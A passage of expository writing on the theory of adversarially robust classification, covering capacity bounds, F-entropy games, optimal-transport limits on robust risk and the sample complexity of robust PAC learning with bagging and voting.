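$$\big|\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\tilde\ell\circ F)-\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\ell\circ F)\big|\;\le\;\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\{\Delta_f\})\;\le\;\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_f(x_i,y_i)$$

The first inequality holds because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The absolute value is needed because the complexity can fall, as it does for the ten points that the adversary can move anywhere. In that case, the fall doesn't indicate robustness, because nearly every classifier in the class fails on every example.

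For a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most K, and a loss with slope at most 1, the right side is at most εK. Width and depth do not appear explicitly, but a product of layer norms usually stands in for K and can grow with both. More seriously, εK does not shrink with more data. Chu replaces the factor 1/√n with a budget that falls like n^(−1/d), but an attacker's budget does not depend on the size of the training set. The replacement also has little effect in high dimensions, and equals 0.998 in Chu's example with 10⁹ examples and 12,288 dimensions. The εK bound is still useful for samples of realistic size. For the network with 78,500 weights and a budget of a tenth of R, it limits the added complexity more tightly than the bound of Xiao and colleagues until there are about 10 billion examples.

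Chu also repeated the MNIST experiment of Yin and colleagues with convolutional networks, again using 1,000 training images. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as the networks became wider and deeper. It was larger with 196 input values than with 3,136, whereas Yin and colleagues found the opposite for linear classifiers. Chu trained the networks against a one-step attack, so their accuracy against stronger attacks may behave differently. Still, the √d in the theory describes the worst classifiers in a class, which training does not necessarily produce.

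## How does a richer class change the empirical risk on adversarial data?

Capacity measures bound how far the adversarial risk can exceed the adversarial empirical risk, but they don't determine how low the adversarial empirical risk can go. A richer class can lower that minimum but never raise it. How much it falls depends on whether the adversary can attack again after the classifier changes, and on how close together inputs with different labels lie.

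### F-entropy

Bose and colleagues measure how hard a distribution Q of labelled inputs is for a class F by the lowest expected loss that any member of F can reach on it:

$$H_F(Q)=\min_{f\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, and they call this quantity the F-entropy of Q. If Q is a finite sample with equal weight on each example, the F-entropy is the lowest empirical risk in the class.

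Suppose that the class F₁ lies inside the class F₂. Then, for every Q,

$$H_{F_1}(Q)\;\ge\;H_{F_2}(Q)$$

because the best classifier in F₁ also belongs to F₂. (If no classifier is exactly the best, the same argument works with classifiers that come arbitrarily close.) Bose and colleagues call the F-entropy a "decreasing" function of the class, but they mean non-increasing, since the extra functions may bring no improvement.

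On the clean three-point data set, a richer class can lower the F-entropy or leave it unchanged. For linear scores wx + b, reversing the sign of w leaves the loss unchanged because the data are symmetric. The loss is also convex, so the average of the two classifiers, which has w = 0, is at least as good as either. The two labels are equally common, so the best constant score is 0 and the F-entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the feature x² allows scores such as c(x² − 1/2), which label all three points correctly. Their loss approaches 0 as c grows, so the F-entropy falls to 0. Adding x³ as well leaves it at 0.

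No class can push the F-entropy below the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, which is the expected conditional entropy:

$$H_F(Q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_y Q(y\,|\,x)\ln Q(y\,|\,x)\Big]$$

At any input, the expected cross-entropy equals the entropy of the true label probabilities plus the KL divergence from them to the classifier's probabilities, and a KL divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal if the class contains the true label probabilities. (The formula that Bose and colleagues print lacks the minus sign. Without it the right side is never positive, and the bound is trivial.)

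When an adversary moves both outer points to 0, the two labels become equally likely there and the conditional entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. This attack raises the F-entropy for the quadratic scores from 0 to 0.69 but leaves it at 0.69 for the linear scores.

### From one distribution to the game

An adversary that moves first picks the permitted distribution with the highest F-entropy, so the max-min value of the game is the maximum of H_F(Q) over the reachable distributions. Let Q₂ be the best attack on the richer class F₂. Then

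$$\max_Q H_{F_1}(Q)\;\ge\;H_{F_1}(Q_2)\;\ge\;H_{F_2}(Q_2)\;=\;\max_Q H_{F_2}(Q)$$

so the max-min value cannot rise when the class grows.

The min-max value cannot rise either, because a classifier's adversarial risk depends only on the classifier, the data and the budget, and adding classifiers cannot raise the minimum. The same holds for mixtures, since every mixture over F₁ is also a mixture over F₂. Neither argument depends on cross-entropy, so both hold for the 0–1 loss. On a sample, an RERM of the richer class therefore has an adversarial empirical risk no higher than that of an RERM of the smaller one. In practice, though, training may end at a worse classifier in the richer class.

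The result also holds with the extra term that Bose and colleagues add for clean reference data. If that term has weight λ, their objective is (1 + λ) times the F-entropy of a mixture that gives weight 1/(1 + λ) to the altered data and λ/(1 + λ) to the clean data. This mixture is itself a single distribution, so the inequality for a single distribution applies to it.

Enlarging the class cannot raise the max-min or the min-max, but it can widen or narrow the gap between them. On the three-point data set with budget 1 and the 0–1 loss, a class that contains only f₁ has a max-min and a min-max of 1. Adding f₂ lowers the max-min to 3/4 but leaves the min-max over single classifiers at 1. Adding the constant classifier −1 lowers both to 1/2.

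### The two crescents

Bose and colleagues illustrated the effect with logistic regression on the two interleaved crescents. They used three nested classes, with linear features, polynomial features up to degree 3, and polynomial features up to degree 5. In each round they found the best classifier for the current altered data, which also gave the F-entropy. They then searched a grid around every point for the change that most increased that classifier's loss. The F-entropy was lower for the larger classes.

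The inequality for a single distribution does not guarantee this outcome, because the attack differed between classes. The inequality for the game applies, but the F-entropy in any one round is only a lower bound on the max-min value. The experiment also alternates between full best replies, which caused cycling in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues. It therefore illustrates the theory on one small data set but is a weak test of it.

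The best attack changes with the class. A uniform shift worked best against linear scores because they have the same slope everywhere. A polynomial's slope varies, so the best attack can move different points of a crescent in different directions. The three-point data set shows this in a simple form. Against the score x, the adversary moves every input with label +1 to the left. Against x² − 1/2, it moves the input at +1 to the left and the input at −1 to the right, so that both end at 0.

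### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

The F-entropy describes a fixed distribution, such as a stored collection of adversarial examples. A low error on that collection can be misleading, because the adversary may attack again after the classifier changes.

The earlier attack on f₁ with budget 1 swapped the inputs at 0 and −1. Suppose we store the resulting three-point data set, in which the point at −1 has label −1 and the points at 0 and +1 have label +1. The table compares the error rates of five classifiers on the clean data, on the stored data, and under a new attack on each classifier.

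| Classifier | Clean data | Stored attack on f₁ | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| f₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Sign of x + 1/2 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Constant −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sign of x² − 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

Within the class {f₁, f₂}, the best error on the stored data is 1/4. If the class grows to include every threshold in either direction, the best error falls to 0, achieved by the sign of x + 1/2. But this classifier misclassifies 3/4 of the data under a fresh attack, and the same 3/4 without any attack. Training on the stored attack would not find the RERM in the larger class, which is a threshold so far from the data that it acts as a constant and has an adversarial risk of 1/2.

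The sign of x + 1/2 gets a perfect score on the stored data because it is always the opposite of f₁, which is wrong about every stored example. Whenever an attack fools a two-label classifier on all of the data, the opposite classifier labels the altered data perfectly. Even without this symmetry, the construction of Zhang and colleagues shows that a large enough network can fit any stored set of adversarial examples in which no input appears with two labels.

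Enlarging the class can lower the error on stored data to zero while the adversarial risk stays high. Mądry and colleagues' training loop avoids this problem by computing a new attack each time it updates the weights.

### Where the gain stops

Even against fresh attacks, the benefit of a richer class has a limit set by the data. On the three-point data set with budget 1, that limit is the adversarial risk of 1/2 that a constant classifier already reaches. Every class that contains a constant classifier therefore has a game value of exactly 1/2, whether it contains nothing else or every possible function. (For {f₁, f₂}, which has no constant classifier, the value with mixtures is 3/4.)

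With a smaller budget, richness matters much more. The table gives the lowest adversarial risk of any single classifier in four classes.

| Class | No attack | Budget 0.4 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f₁, f₂} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| All thresholds, in either direction | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Signs of polynomials of degree up to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All functions | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

At a budget of 0.4, the sign of x² − 1/4 classifies every point correctly under any attack, while any threshold misclassifies at least one of the outer points. When the budget reaches 1/2, the lowest risk that any classifier can reach jumps from 0 to 1/2, and no classifier does better than a constant one. This happens because the adversary can now move the inputs at 0 and +1 to the same point, 1/2, and the inputs at 0 and −1 to −1/2.

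### The optimal-transport formula

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found a general formula for this limit when there are two equally common labels. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here the two distributions are P₀ and P₁, the inputs with each label. Pair every input from P₀ with one from P₁, and charge 1 for each pair more than 2ε apart and nothing for the others. If D_ε is the lowest average charge that any pairing achieves, the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier is

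$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(P_0,P_1)\big)$$

The lower bound holds because the adversary can move both inputs of a free pair, which have different labels and are at most 2ε apart, to their midpoint. Any classifier must then be wrong about at least one of them. The share of free pairs is 1 − D_ε, and the classifier is wrong on at least half of the mass of each pair.

For a finite sample, the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory shows that some classifier reaches the bound. Suppose the sample has N examples of each label, and two examples with different labels are connected if they lie within 2ε of each other. Let M be the largest number of connected pairs that share no example. The theorem guarantees that some set of M examples includes at least one end of every connection. If a classifier ignores these M examples, no connections remain among the others, so it can assign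 each one's label to everything within ε of it without conflict. It then errs on at most M of the 2N examples, and M/(2N) is the value of the formula.

Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof using Strassen's theorem, which expresses the optimal value of a transport problem as a maximum over sets of inputs. They also showed that the limit stays the same if the region labelled 1 must be a closed set.

The formula holds on the three-point data set, where every input with label −1 is at distance 1 from every input with label +1. With a budget of 1, all these pairs are free, so D_ε is 0 and the lowest risk is 1/2. With a budget of 0.4, the free distance is only 0.8, so no pair is free, D_ε is 1, and the lowest risk is 0.

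For a limited class, the formula gives only a lower bound, and how close the class comes depends on the data. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that linear classifiers reach the limit exactly when the two labels follow bell curves with opposite means and the same covariance. If the features are independent with variance 1 and means ±μᵢ, and the budget ε is in the maximum norm, the lowest adversarial risk is

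$$\Phi(-\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\sum_i \max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}$$

where Φ(−α) is the share of a standard bell curve below −α. Take one feature with a mean of 2 and a hundred features with means of 0.2. Without an attack, the lowest risk is 0.2%. With a budget of 0.2, the adversary can erase all the weak features, and the lowest risk rises to 3.6%. The best classifier for clean data relies partly on the weak features and errs on about 10% of the attacked data. The remedy is a different linear classifier, since no richer class can go below 3.6%.

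The result changes if the two labels have different standard deviations, such as 3 and 1, with both means at 0. Pydi and Jog proved that the best classifier in this case assigns the label with the smaller standard deviation inside an interval and the other label outside it, with or without an attack. Their formula gives the table's figures for intervals, and a similar calculation gives those for thresholds.

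| Lowest risk | No attack | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Intervals | 25.8% | 36.0% |
| Gain from the richer class | 12.1 points | 7.0 points |

The richer class still helps under attack, but in this example the adversary removes over 40% of its advantage.

### How far apart are the labels in image data?

The limit matters for photographs only if images with different labels are close together. Both papers tested this by computing the best pairing of real images. Pydi and Jog used labels 3 and 5 of four data sets (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10). For CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, the lowest possible adversarial risk on the images stayed at 0 for budgets up to 40/255, five times the usual 8/255. They found very similar results for other pairs of labels.

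A lowest risk of 0 means that no two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other. Then, for any number of labels, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training image has zero adversarial training error. Suppose the adversary moves an image x by at most ε to x′. Any training image with a different label is more than 2ε from x, so it is more than ε from x′. Since x is within ε of x′, the nearest training image has the right label. At the usual budget, the images therefore don't prevent a rich enough class from fitting CIFAR-10 robustly, at least for the pairs of labels measured. The VGG-19 network of Xiao and colleagues came close, with a training error of 0.02% under attack.

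Separation also helps explain the attacks of Bose and colleagues. When F contains all functions, a generator can raise the F-entropy only by making inputs with different labels coincide, and the images are too far apart for that. Yet their generator pushed the error rates of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks above 80% with a budget of about 8/255. The weakness it exploited must lie mainly in the networks and their training rather than in overlapping labels.

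Bhagoji and colleagues compared the limit with the error rates of adversarially trained networks. They used 2,000 training images for each of labels 3 and 7 from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and measured the budget in the Euclidean norm. They trained the networks to tell the two labels apart and attacked them on the same images. The networks' error rates were above the limit, and the gap widened as the budget grew, most on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, since a stronger attack might have found more errors.

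Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that attacks with these larger budgets leave much of the data close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, either the network's class was too limited or the training algorithm failed to find a good classifier in it. Overlap between the labels cannot be the cause there, because Pydi and Jog report that the limit is still 0 at a budget of 3.

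The limit can be 0 on a sample but higher across all images of the same kind, because new images fill the space between the old ones and some may lie close to images with another label. Pydi and Jog explored this by replacing each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise around it. For CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 3, no classifier could have an adversarial risk below 0.25 on the resulting distribution. But the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value was half the average distance between two whole images, or about 28 times the typical difference between two images in a single value. Noise that strong hides the picture completely, so we can infer little about natural photographs from this result.

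### From the sample to the population

The game value on a sample tends to be lower than the population value. For any fixed classifier, the adversarial empirical risk equals the adversarial risk on average over samples. But the classifier player picks the best classifier for each sample, and the average of these minimums cannot exceed the lowest adversarial risk of any one classifier. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) studies how the sample value approaches the population value for the richest possible class, which contains every measurable classifier. Its classifiers may output probabilities, and the loss is the probability of a wrong label.

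With a hard budget, the value can jump when the data barely change. Kim and Kwon place three equally common labels at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a budget of 1 and distance measured as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. The adversary can move all three points to the origin, where any classifier is wrong with probability 2/3. If the third point shifts left by any amount, however small, the adversary can no longer make it meet either of the others, and the value drops to 1/3. The best classifier also jumps, because at the origin it must give each label a probability of 1/3 before the shift but give the third label a probability of 0 afterwards.

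A sample can therefore closely resemble the population and still have a very different value. As the sample distribution converges to the population distribution, the sample's value may stay below the population's, but it cannot stay above it in the limit.

To remove the jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the hard budget with a smooth charge for moving, such as

$$c(x,x')=\Big(\frac{d(x,x')}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{p},\qquad p>1$$

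which the adversary must subtract from the loss it causes. Since the loss is at most 1, a move longer than ε never pays. Shorter moves are no longer free, but their cost tends to zero as p grows, and the hard budget is the limiting case.

Their first theorem describes how much the value varies from sample to sample. Let V_n be the value on n examples, and let s(x, y) be the highest loss, after subtracting the charge, that the adversary can cause on the example (x, y) against the best classifier for the population. If the solution of the game's dual problem is unique, then

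$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb{E}[V_n]\big)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;\mathrm{Var}\,s(x,y)\big)$$

so for large n, V_n varies like an ordinary average of n independent losses. Since s lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 1/2. With 10,000 examples, V_n typically varies by about half a percentage point or less. Kim and Kwon prove the uniqueness for two labels if the inputs with each label have a density and a connected support, unless the best attack pairs off all of the data.

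The theorem compares V_n with its average over samples, which may be well below the population value. V_n can therefore be nearly the same across samples and still be too low. A second theorem compares the sample and population values directly, but only after random noise is added to the inputs in both, so it applies to a slightly different problem.

Without the noise, the guarantee is much weaker. Kim and Kwon bound the excess risk of the best classifier for the sample by a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population, which is the average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. The same argument bounds the error in the value. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this distance shrinks in general only like n^(−1/d), so halving the bound takes 2^d times as many examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with 50,000 examples the factor n^(−1/d)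 is 0.996. If the data lie close to a set of lower dimension, that dimension roughly takes the place of d. With ten dimensions, the factor would be about 0.34.

These rates result from allowing every measurable classifier. Kim and Kwon leave classes of neural networks to future work. For a smaller class, the difference between the two values is also bounded by the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial loss class, which can shrink like 1/√n regardless of the dimension. But the lowest risk may be higher in a smaller class.

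## How many examples does robust learning need?

A classifier's adversarial risk equals its adversarial empirical risk plus a gap:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\hat R_\varepsilon(f)+\big(R_\varepsilon(f)-\hat R_\varepsilon(f)\big)$$

A richer class can lower the first term, but only to a limit set by how close inputs with different labels are to each other. It may also raise the second term, because more of its classifiers can do well on the sample by luck. More examples shrink the gap, so we need to know how many a class of a given capacity requires.

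In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d of the class. To achieve an error within η of the best member's with probability at least 1 − p, the best learners need on the order of (d + log(1/p))/η examples in the realizable case, where some member makes no errors, and (d + log(1/p))/η² in the agnostic case, which drops this assumption. Robust learning uses the same two cases, but realizable now means that some member has zero adversarial risk. Most of the theory lets the adversary replace an input x with any point in a set U(x) that the learner knows in advance. Under a perturbation budget, U(x) is a ball around x, but the guarantees below hold for any choice of sets.

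### A class that no proper learner can learn

A proper learner must output a member of the class. This requirement barely limits ordinary learning, where minimising the empirical risk is proper and nearly optimal, but it can make adversarially robust learning impossible. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of examples, even in the realizable case.

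Three inputs are enough to illustrate the idea. They are at 0, 10 and 20, all with label +1, and the adversary has a budget of 1. The class has three classifiers. Each outputs −1 at a single point (0.2, 10.2 or 20.2) and +1 everywhere else, so the adversary can fool each classifier at exactly one input. Only two of the three inputs occur in the data, equally often, and the learner doesn't know which two. The classifier whose bad point is next to the missing input has an adversarial risk of 0. If the learner sees one example, at 0, it can rule out the classifier that fails there, but the other two fit the example equally well. One has a risk of 0 and the other a risk of 1/2, so guessing between them gives an average risk of 1/4.

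To make learners with n examples fail, Montasser and colleagues use 3n inputs that are far apart. The class has one classifier for each way of choosing n of these inputs. Each classifier outputs −1 at one point near each of its chosen inputs, and no two classifiers share such a point. The data are spread evenly over 2n of the inputs. After n examples, at least 2n inputs remain unseen, and each has probability at least 1/2 of being among the 2n that occur in the data. Every classifier in the class fails on n inputs, so on average it fails on at least n/2 of the 2n that occur. The expected adversarial risk is therefore at least 1/4, and for some distribution the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

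The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two classifiers output −1 at the same point, as with the four classifiers that illustrated the adversarial VC dimension. To rule out every sample size with a single class, Montasser and colleagues combined one such class for each n, on separate groups of inputs. Each classifier also outputs −1 at the original inputs of every group but its own, so choosing a classifier from another group doesn't help the learner. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1.

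RERM fails on this class because many members have zero adversarial empirical risk and nothing in the sample favours the right one. Switching to a surrogate loss or adding a regulariser doesn't help, since any rule that returns a member of the class has the same problem. Within a single group, every classifier labels all the clean inputs correctly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the attack.

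The constant classifier +1 would solve the problem. It is not in the class, but a majority vote produces it. In the example with three inputs, at most one of the three classifiers is wrong at any point, so their vote is +1 everywhere. Adding the constant to the class would also make proper learning possible in the realizable case, because a learner could output it. A richer class can therefore need fewer examples, provided that the learner picks the right member, which RERM might not do.

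### Learning with a vote

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension. Their learner works as follows in the realizable case.

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, proportional to d. This gives a finite pool of classifiers.
2. Collect all the points that the adversary can reach from the training inputs. There may be infinitely many, but the pool can label them in only finitely many ways, so one point of each kind is enough.
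3. Apply boosting, a method that repeatedly gives more weight to the points that earlier choices got wrong. In each round, pick a classifier from the pool with a weighted error rate below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point.
4. Keep a number of these classifiers of order d*, the dual VC dimension, selected so that their majority vote is still right at every point.

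The dual dimension matters because the kept classifiers must reproduce the vote shares at all points at once. If points and classifiers swap roles, this becomes an ordinary sampling problem for a class of VC dimension d*.

The resulting vote has zero adversarial empirical risk. It also does well on new data, because a small part of the sample determines it. Each of the roughly d* classifiers comes from roughly d examples, so about r = d·d* examples determine the vote, and the other n − r serve as a test. With probability at least 1 − p, the adversarial risk is at most

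$$\frac{r\ln n+\ln(1/p)}{n-r}$$

The learner therefore needs on the order of d·d*/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. For half-spaces, where d* is about d, this is roughly d²/η. In the worst case, d* grows exponentially with d. When d = 10, it can reach 2,047, which makes d·d* 20,470, while ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to 10. The learner also calls RERM on the order of n^d times, which is around 10³⁰ calls for n = 1,000 examples and d = 10.

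### Which classes can be learned at all?

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the adversary can move every input to every other, one example is enough to learn the class of all functions, because only the two constant classifiers can be robustly correct. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a more natural example, in which inputs have infinitely many features and the adversary can change all but d of them arbitrarily. Linear classifiers on these inputs have an infinite VC dimension, but a learner that uses only the d features the adversary can't change needs a number of examples proportional to d.

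Their general answer uses a graph. Each vertex is a data set of n examples that some member of the class labels correctly under every attack. An edge connects two data sets if they differ in a single example, the two versions of that example have opposite labels, and the adversary can move both inputs to the same point. A learner that has seen the shared examples and must label that point cannot tell which data set it came from. The learner has to favour one of them, which gives the edge a direction.

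Choosing all the directions so that no data set loses too often gives a learner. With 2n − 1 examples, this learner's expected adversarial risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n examples. The graph also gives a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable against the given adversary. The number of examples needed is proportional to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors. In 2022 it was still an open question whether this dimension could be much larger than the VC dimension.

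The same paper identifies a limit of adversarial training, which uses the permitted changes only around the training inputs. For one class, every learner of this kind fails against some adversary, whereas a learner given the permitted changes around every input needs no examples. That class has infinite VC dimension, so the result doesn't conflict with the guarantees for classes of finite VC dimension.

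### Bagging brings the cost down to d

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the factor d* by using bagging, a method the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same procedure on many random resamplings of the data and combines the results by vote. Montasser uses RERM as the procedure.

1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
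2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples. This is a bootstrap sample, and it leaves out about 37% of those examples on average.
3. Run RERM on the bootstrap sample.
4. Repeat this a number of times of order d* + log(1/p), and output the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

In the realizable case, with probability at least 1 − p, the vote has an adversarial risk of at most

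$$C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/p)}{n}$$

for some constant C. The dual dimension now affects only the number of classifiers in the vote. With d = 10, the number of examples is proportional to 10 rather than to as much as 20,470. The result also improves the earlier bounds for an adversary with at most k alternatives per input. Proper learners sometimes need a factor of log k, but the vote does not.

A vote succeeds where a single RERM fails because the adversary has to find one altered input that fools at least half of the classifiers. Let f_S be the RERM for a random sample S, and compare

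$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\mathbf 1[f_S(x')\ne y]\Big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\Pr_S\big[f_S(x')\ne y\big]\Big]$$

The left side is the expected adversarial risk of a single RERM, where the adversary sees each classifier and picks a separate x′ for it. On the hard class, this risk can stay above a positive constant no matter how large the sample is. On the right side, the adversary must use the same x′ against the whole collection of RERMs, and the risk is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

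The right-hand side is small because the best x′ for each input does not depend on the learner's sample, so we can fix it in advance and call it φ(x). Labelling φ(x) correctly is an ordinary learning problem with a VC dimension of at most d. Every RERM withstands all attacks on its training inputs, so it labels φ(x) correctly for each of them, and the ordinary theory applies. The argument fails against a single RERM because the worst x′ changes with the classifier.

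### How many times must the learner call RERM?

Montasser also proved that the number of calls cannot be much smaller in general. For every d, there are classes with VC dimension d and dual dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can fail. For some class and some realizable distribution, the learner's adversarial risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. When d = 10, for example, 2,046 calls are not always enough. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three empirical risk minimisers is optimal.

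The proof sets B = 2^d − 1, so that d* = 2B + 1. At every point of interest, all but at most B of the classifiers agree on a label. For any group of at most B classifiers and either label, there is a point where exactly that group disagrees and all the others output that label. Suppose RERM has returned 2B classifiers, divided into two halves. At one point, the first half outputs −1 and all other classifiers output +1. At another, the second half outputs +1 and all other classifiers output −1. The table shows the outputs at these two points.

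| | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| **First half of the returned classifiers** | −1 | −1 |
| **Second half of the returned classifiers** | +1 | +1 |
| **All other classifiers** | +1 | −1 |

The returned classifiers treat the two points identically, so no vote among them can distinguish the points. The classifier with zero adversarial risk is almost certainly in the last row, because the class is so large that RERM is unlikely to return it. Since the points are randomly shuffled, the learner can do little better than guess which is which. This limit applies only to learners that access the class through RERM, and the construction uses an artificial adversary rather than a norm ball. For many natural classes, such as half-spaces, d* is close to d anyway.

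### At most 60d errors

One month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gave an independent proof of the realizable result and an optimal bound for the agnostic case. Its method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. The exact version runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote. This paper and the earlier one both disclose that AI models contributed to the ideas, and Hanneke and Shaeiri name ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

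In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri count leave-one-out errors on a sample of n examples on which some member of the class withstands every attack. They remove each example in turn, compute the vote from the others, and count an error if the adversary can alter the removed example so that the vote is wrong. They show that the number of errors, q, is at most 60d, whatever the size of the sample.

**Many subsets make many errors.** Half of all subsets omit a given hard example. The vote over those subsets is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of their classifiers are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all 2^n classifiers. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier therefore makes at least q/4 errors on the q altered inputs. Let s be the share of classifiers that make at least q/5 errors. None makes more than q, so

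$$s\,q+(1-s)\,\frac q5\;\ge\;\frac q4$$

and s is at least 1/16.

**No single pattern of errors can occur too often.** The labels are fixed, so a classifier's pattern of right and wrong answers on the altered inputs corresponds to a labeling of them. By Sauer's lemma there are at most (eq/d)^d such patterns when q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

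$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

different subsets. But RERM withstands every attack on the examples it was given, so a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ cannot have had example i in its subset. All the subsets behind this pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n−q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\Big(\frac{eq}{d}\Big)^d$$

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows only like a power of q. The inequality already fails at q = 60d. With d = 1, the left side is then 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. So q must be below 60d.

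A removed example can serve as a new test example, since it comes from the same distribution and was not used in the vote. The expected adversarial risk of a vote based on n − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/n. With d = 10, about 6,000 examples bring this below 10%. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri compute such votes for many initial segments of the sample and take a majority of the votes. Running RERM on all 2^n subsets is impractical, but a random selection of subsets is enough for each segment. The number of subsets needed is of order d* plus a logarithmic term.

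### The agnostic case

When no member of the class withstands every attack, a simple majority is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep the share of classifiers that output 1, averaged over a range of initial segments. They then use the last third of the sample to learn how large this share must be before the final classifier outputs 1. If R* is the lowest adversarial risk in the class, the result has, with probability at least 1 − p, an adversarial risk of at most

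$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\ln(1/p))}{n}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/p)}{n}\right)$$

When R* is zero, only the last term remains, which gives the realizable bound. Otherwise, the bound implies that on the order of (d + log(1/p))/η² examples are enough. Montasser's agnostic bound multiplies d by an extra factor of log² n.

No learner can do better in general, because the problem includes ordinary learning as the case where the adversary cannot change anything, and ordinary learning already has matching lower bounds. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has "no additional distribution-free statistical cost", up to constant factors.

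A proper learner can succeed when some member of the class can stand in for a majority vote. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of members, some member of the class agrees with their majority at every point where less than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with it. Thresholds on a line have projection number 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (kd log k + log(1/p))/η examples in the realizable case. In the class where every proper learner fails, k is infinite. Each member of that class is wrong at some point where all the others are right, so in a collection of N members, each disagrees with the majority at a point where only a fraction 1/N of the collection does.

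### Votes and mixed strategies

The right-hand side of Montasser's comparison is the adversarial risk of a mixture of RERMs. If the adversary can fool the majority vote on an example, it can fool the mixture on that example with probability at least 1/2, so the vote's adversarial risk is at most twice the mixture's. The vote is one of the threshold classifiers that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues derive from a mixture. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner searches for the best threshold.

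Bagging does not solve the game, since its voting weights come from random resampling and need not be those of an equilibrium. An optimal mixed strategy lowers the risk on a known distribution by preventing the adversary from tailoring its attack to one classifier. In the realizable case, some single classifier already has zero adversarial risk, so the value of the game is zero and mixing cannot lower it. Voting helps in that case because the learner cannot identify that classifier from the sample.

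### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

An earlier result seems to contradict the claim of no additional cost. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study data with two equally common labels, ±1. An input with label y follows a bell curve in d dimensions with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). (Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension d, so the letter keeps its meaning.)

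One example is enough for ordinary learning here. Using w = yx as the weights gives an error rate of at most 1% with high probability. When d is large, the noise in each coordinate of w is larger than the signal, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up the coordinates.

Under an attack in the maximum norm, the noise no longer cancels. Suppose the learner averages yx over n examples. The clean margin is about d. The noise in each weight is about σ/√n, and while it exceeds the signal, ‖w‖₁ is roughly dσ/√n. The attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is of order εd^(5/4)/√n. This stays below d only if n is at least of order

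$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

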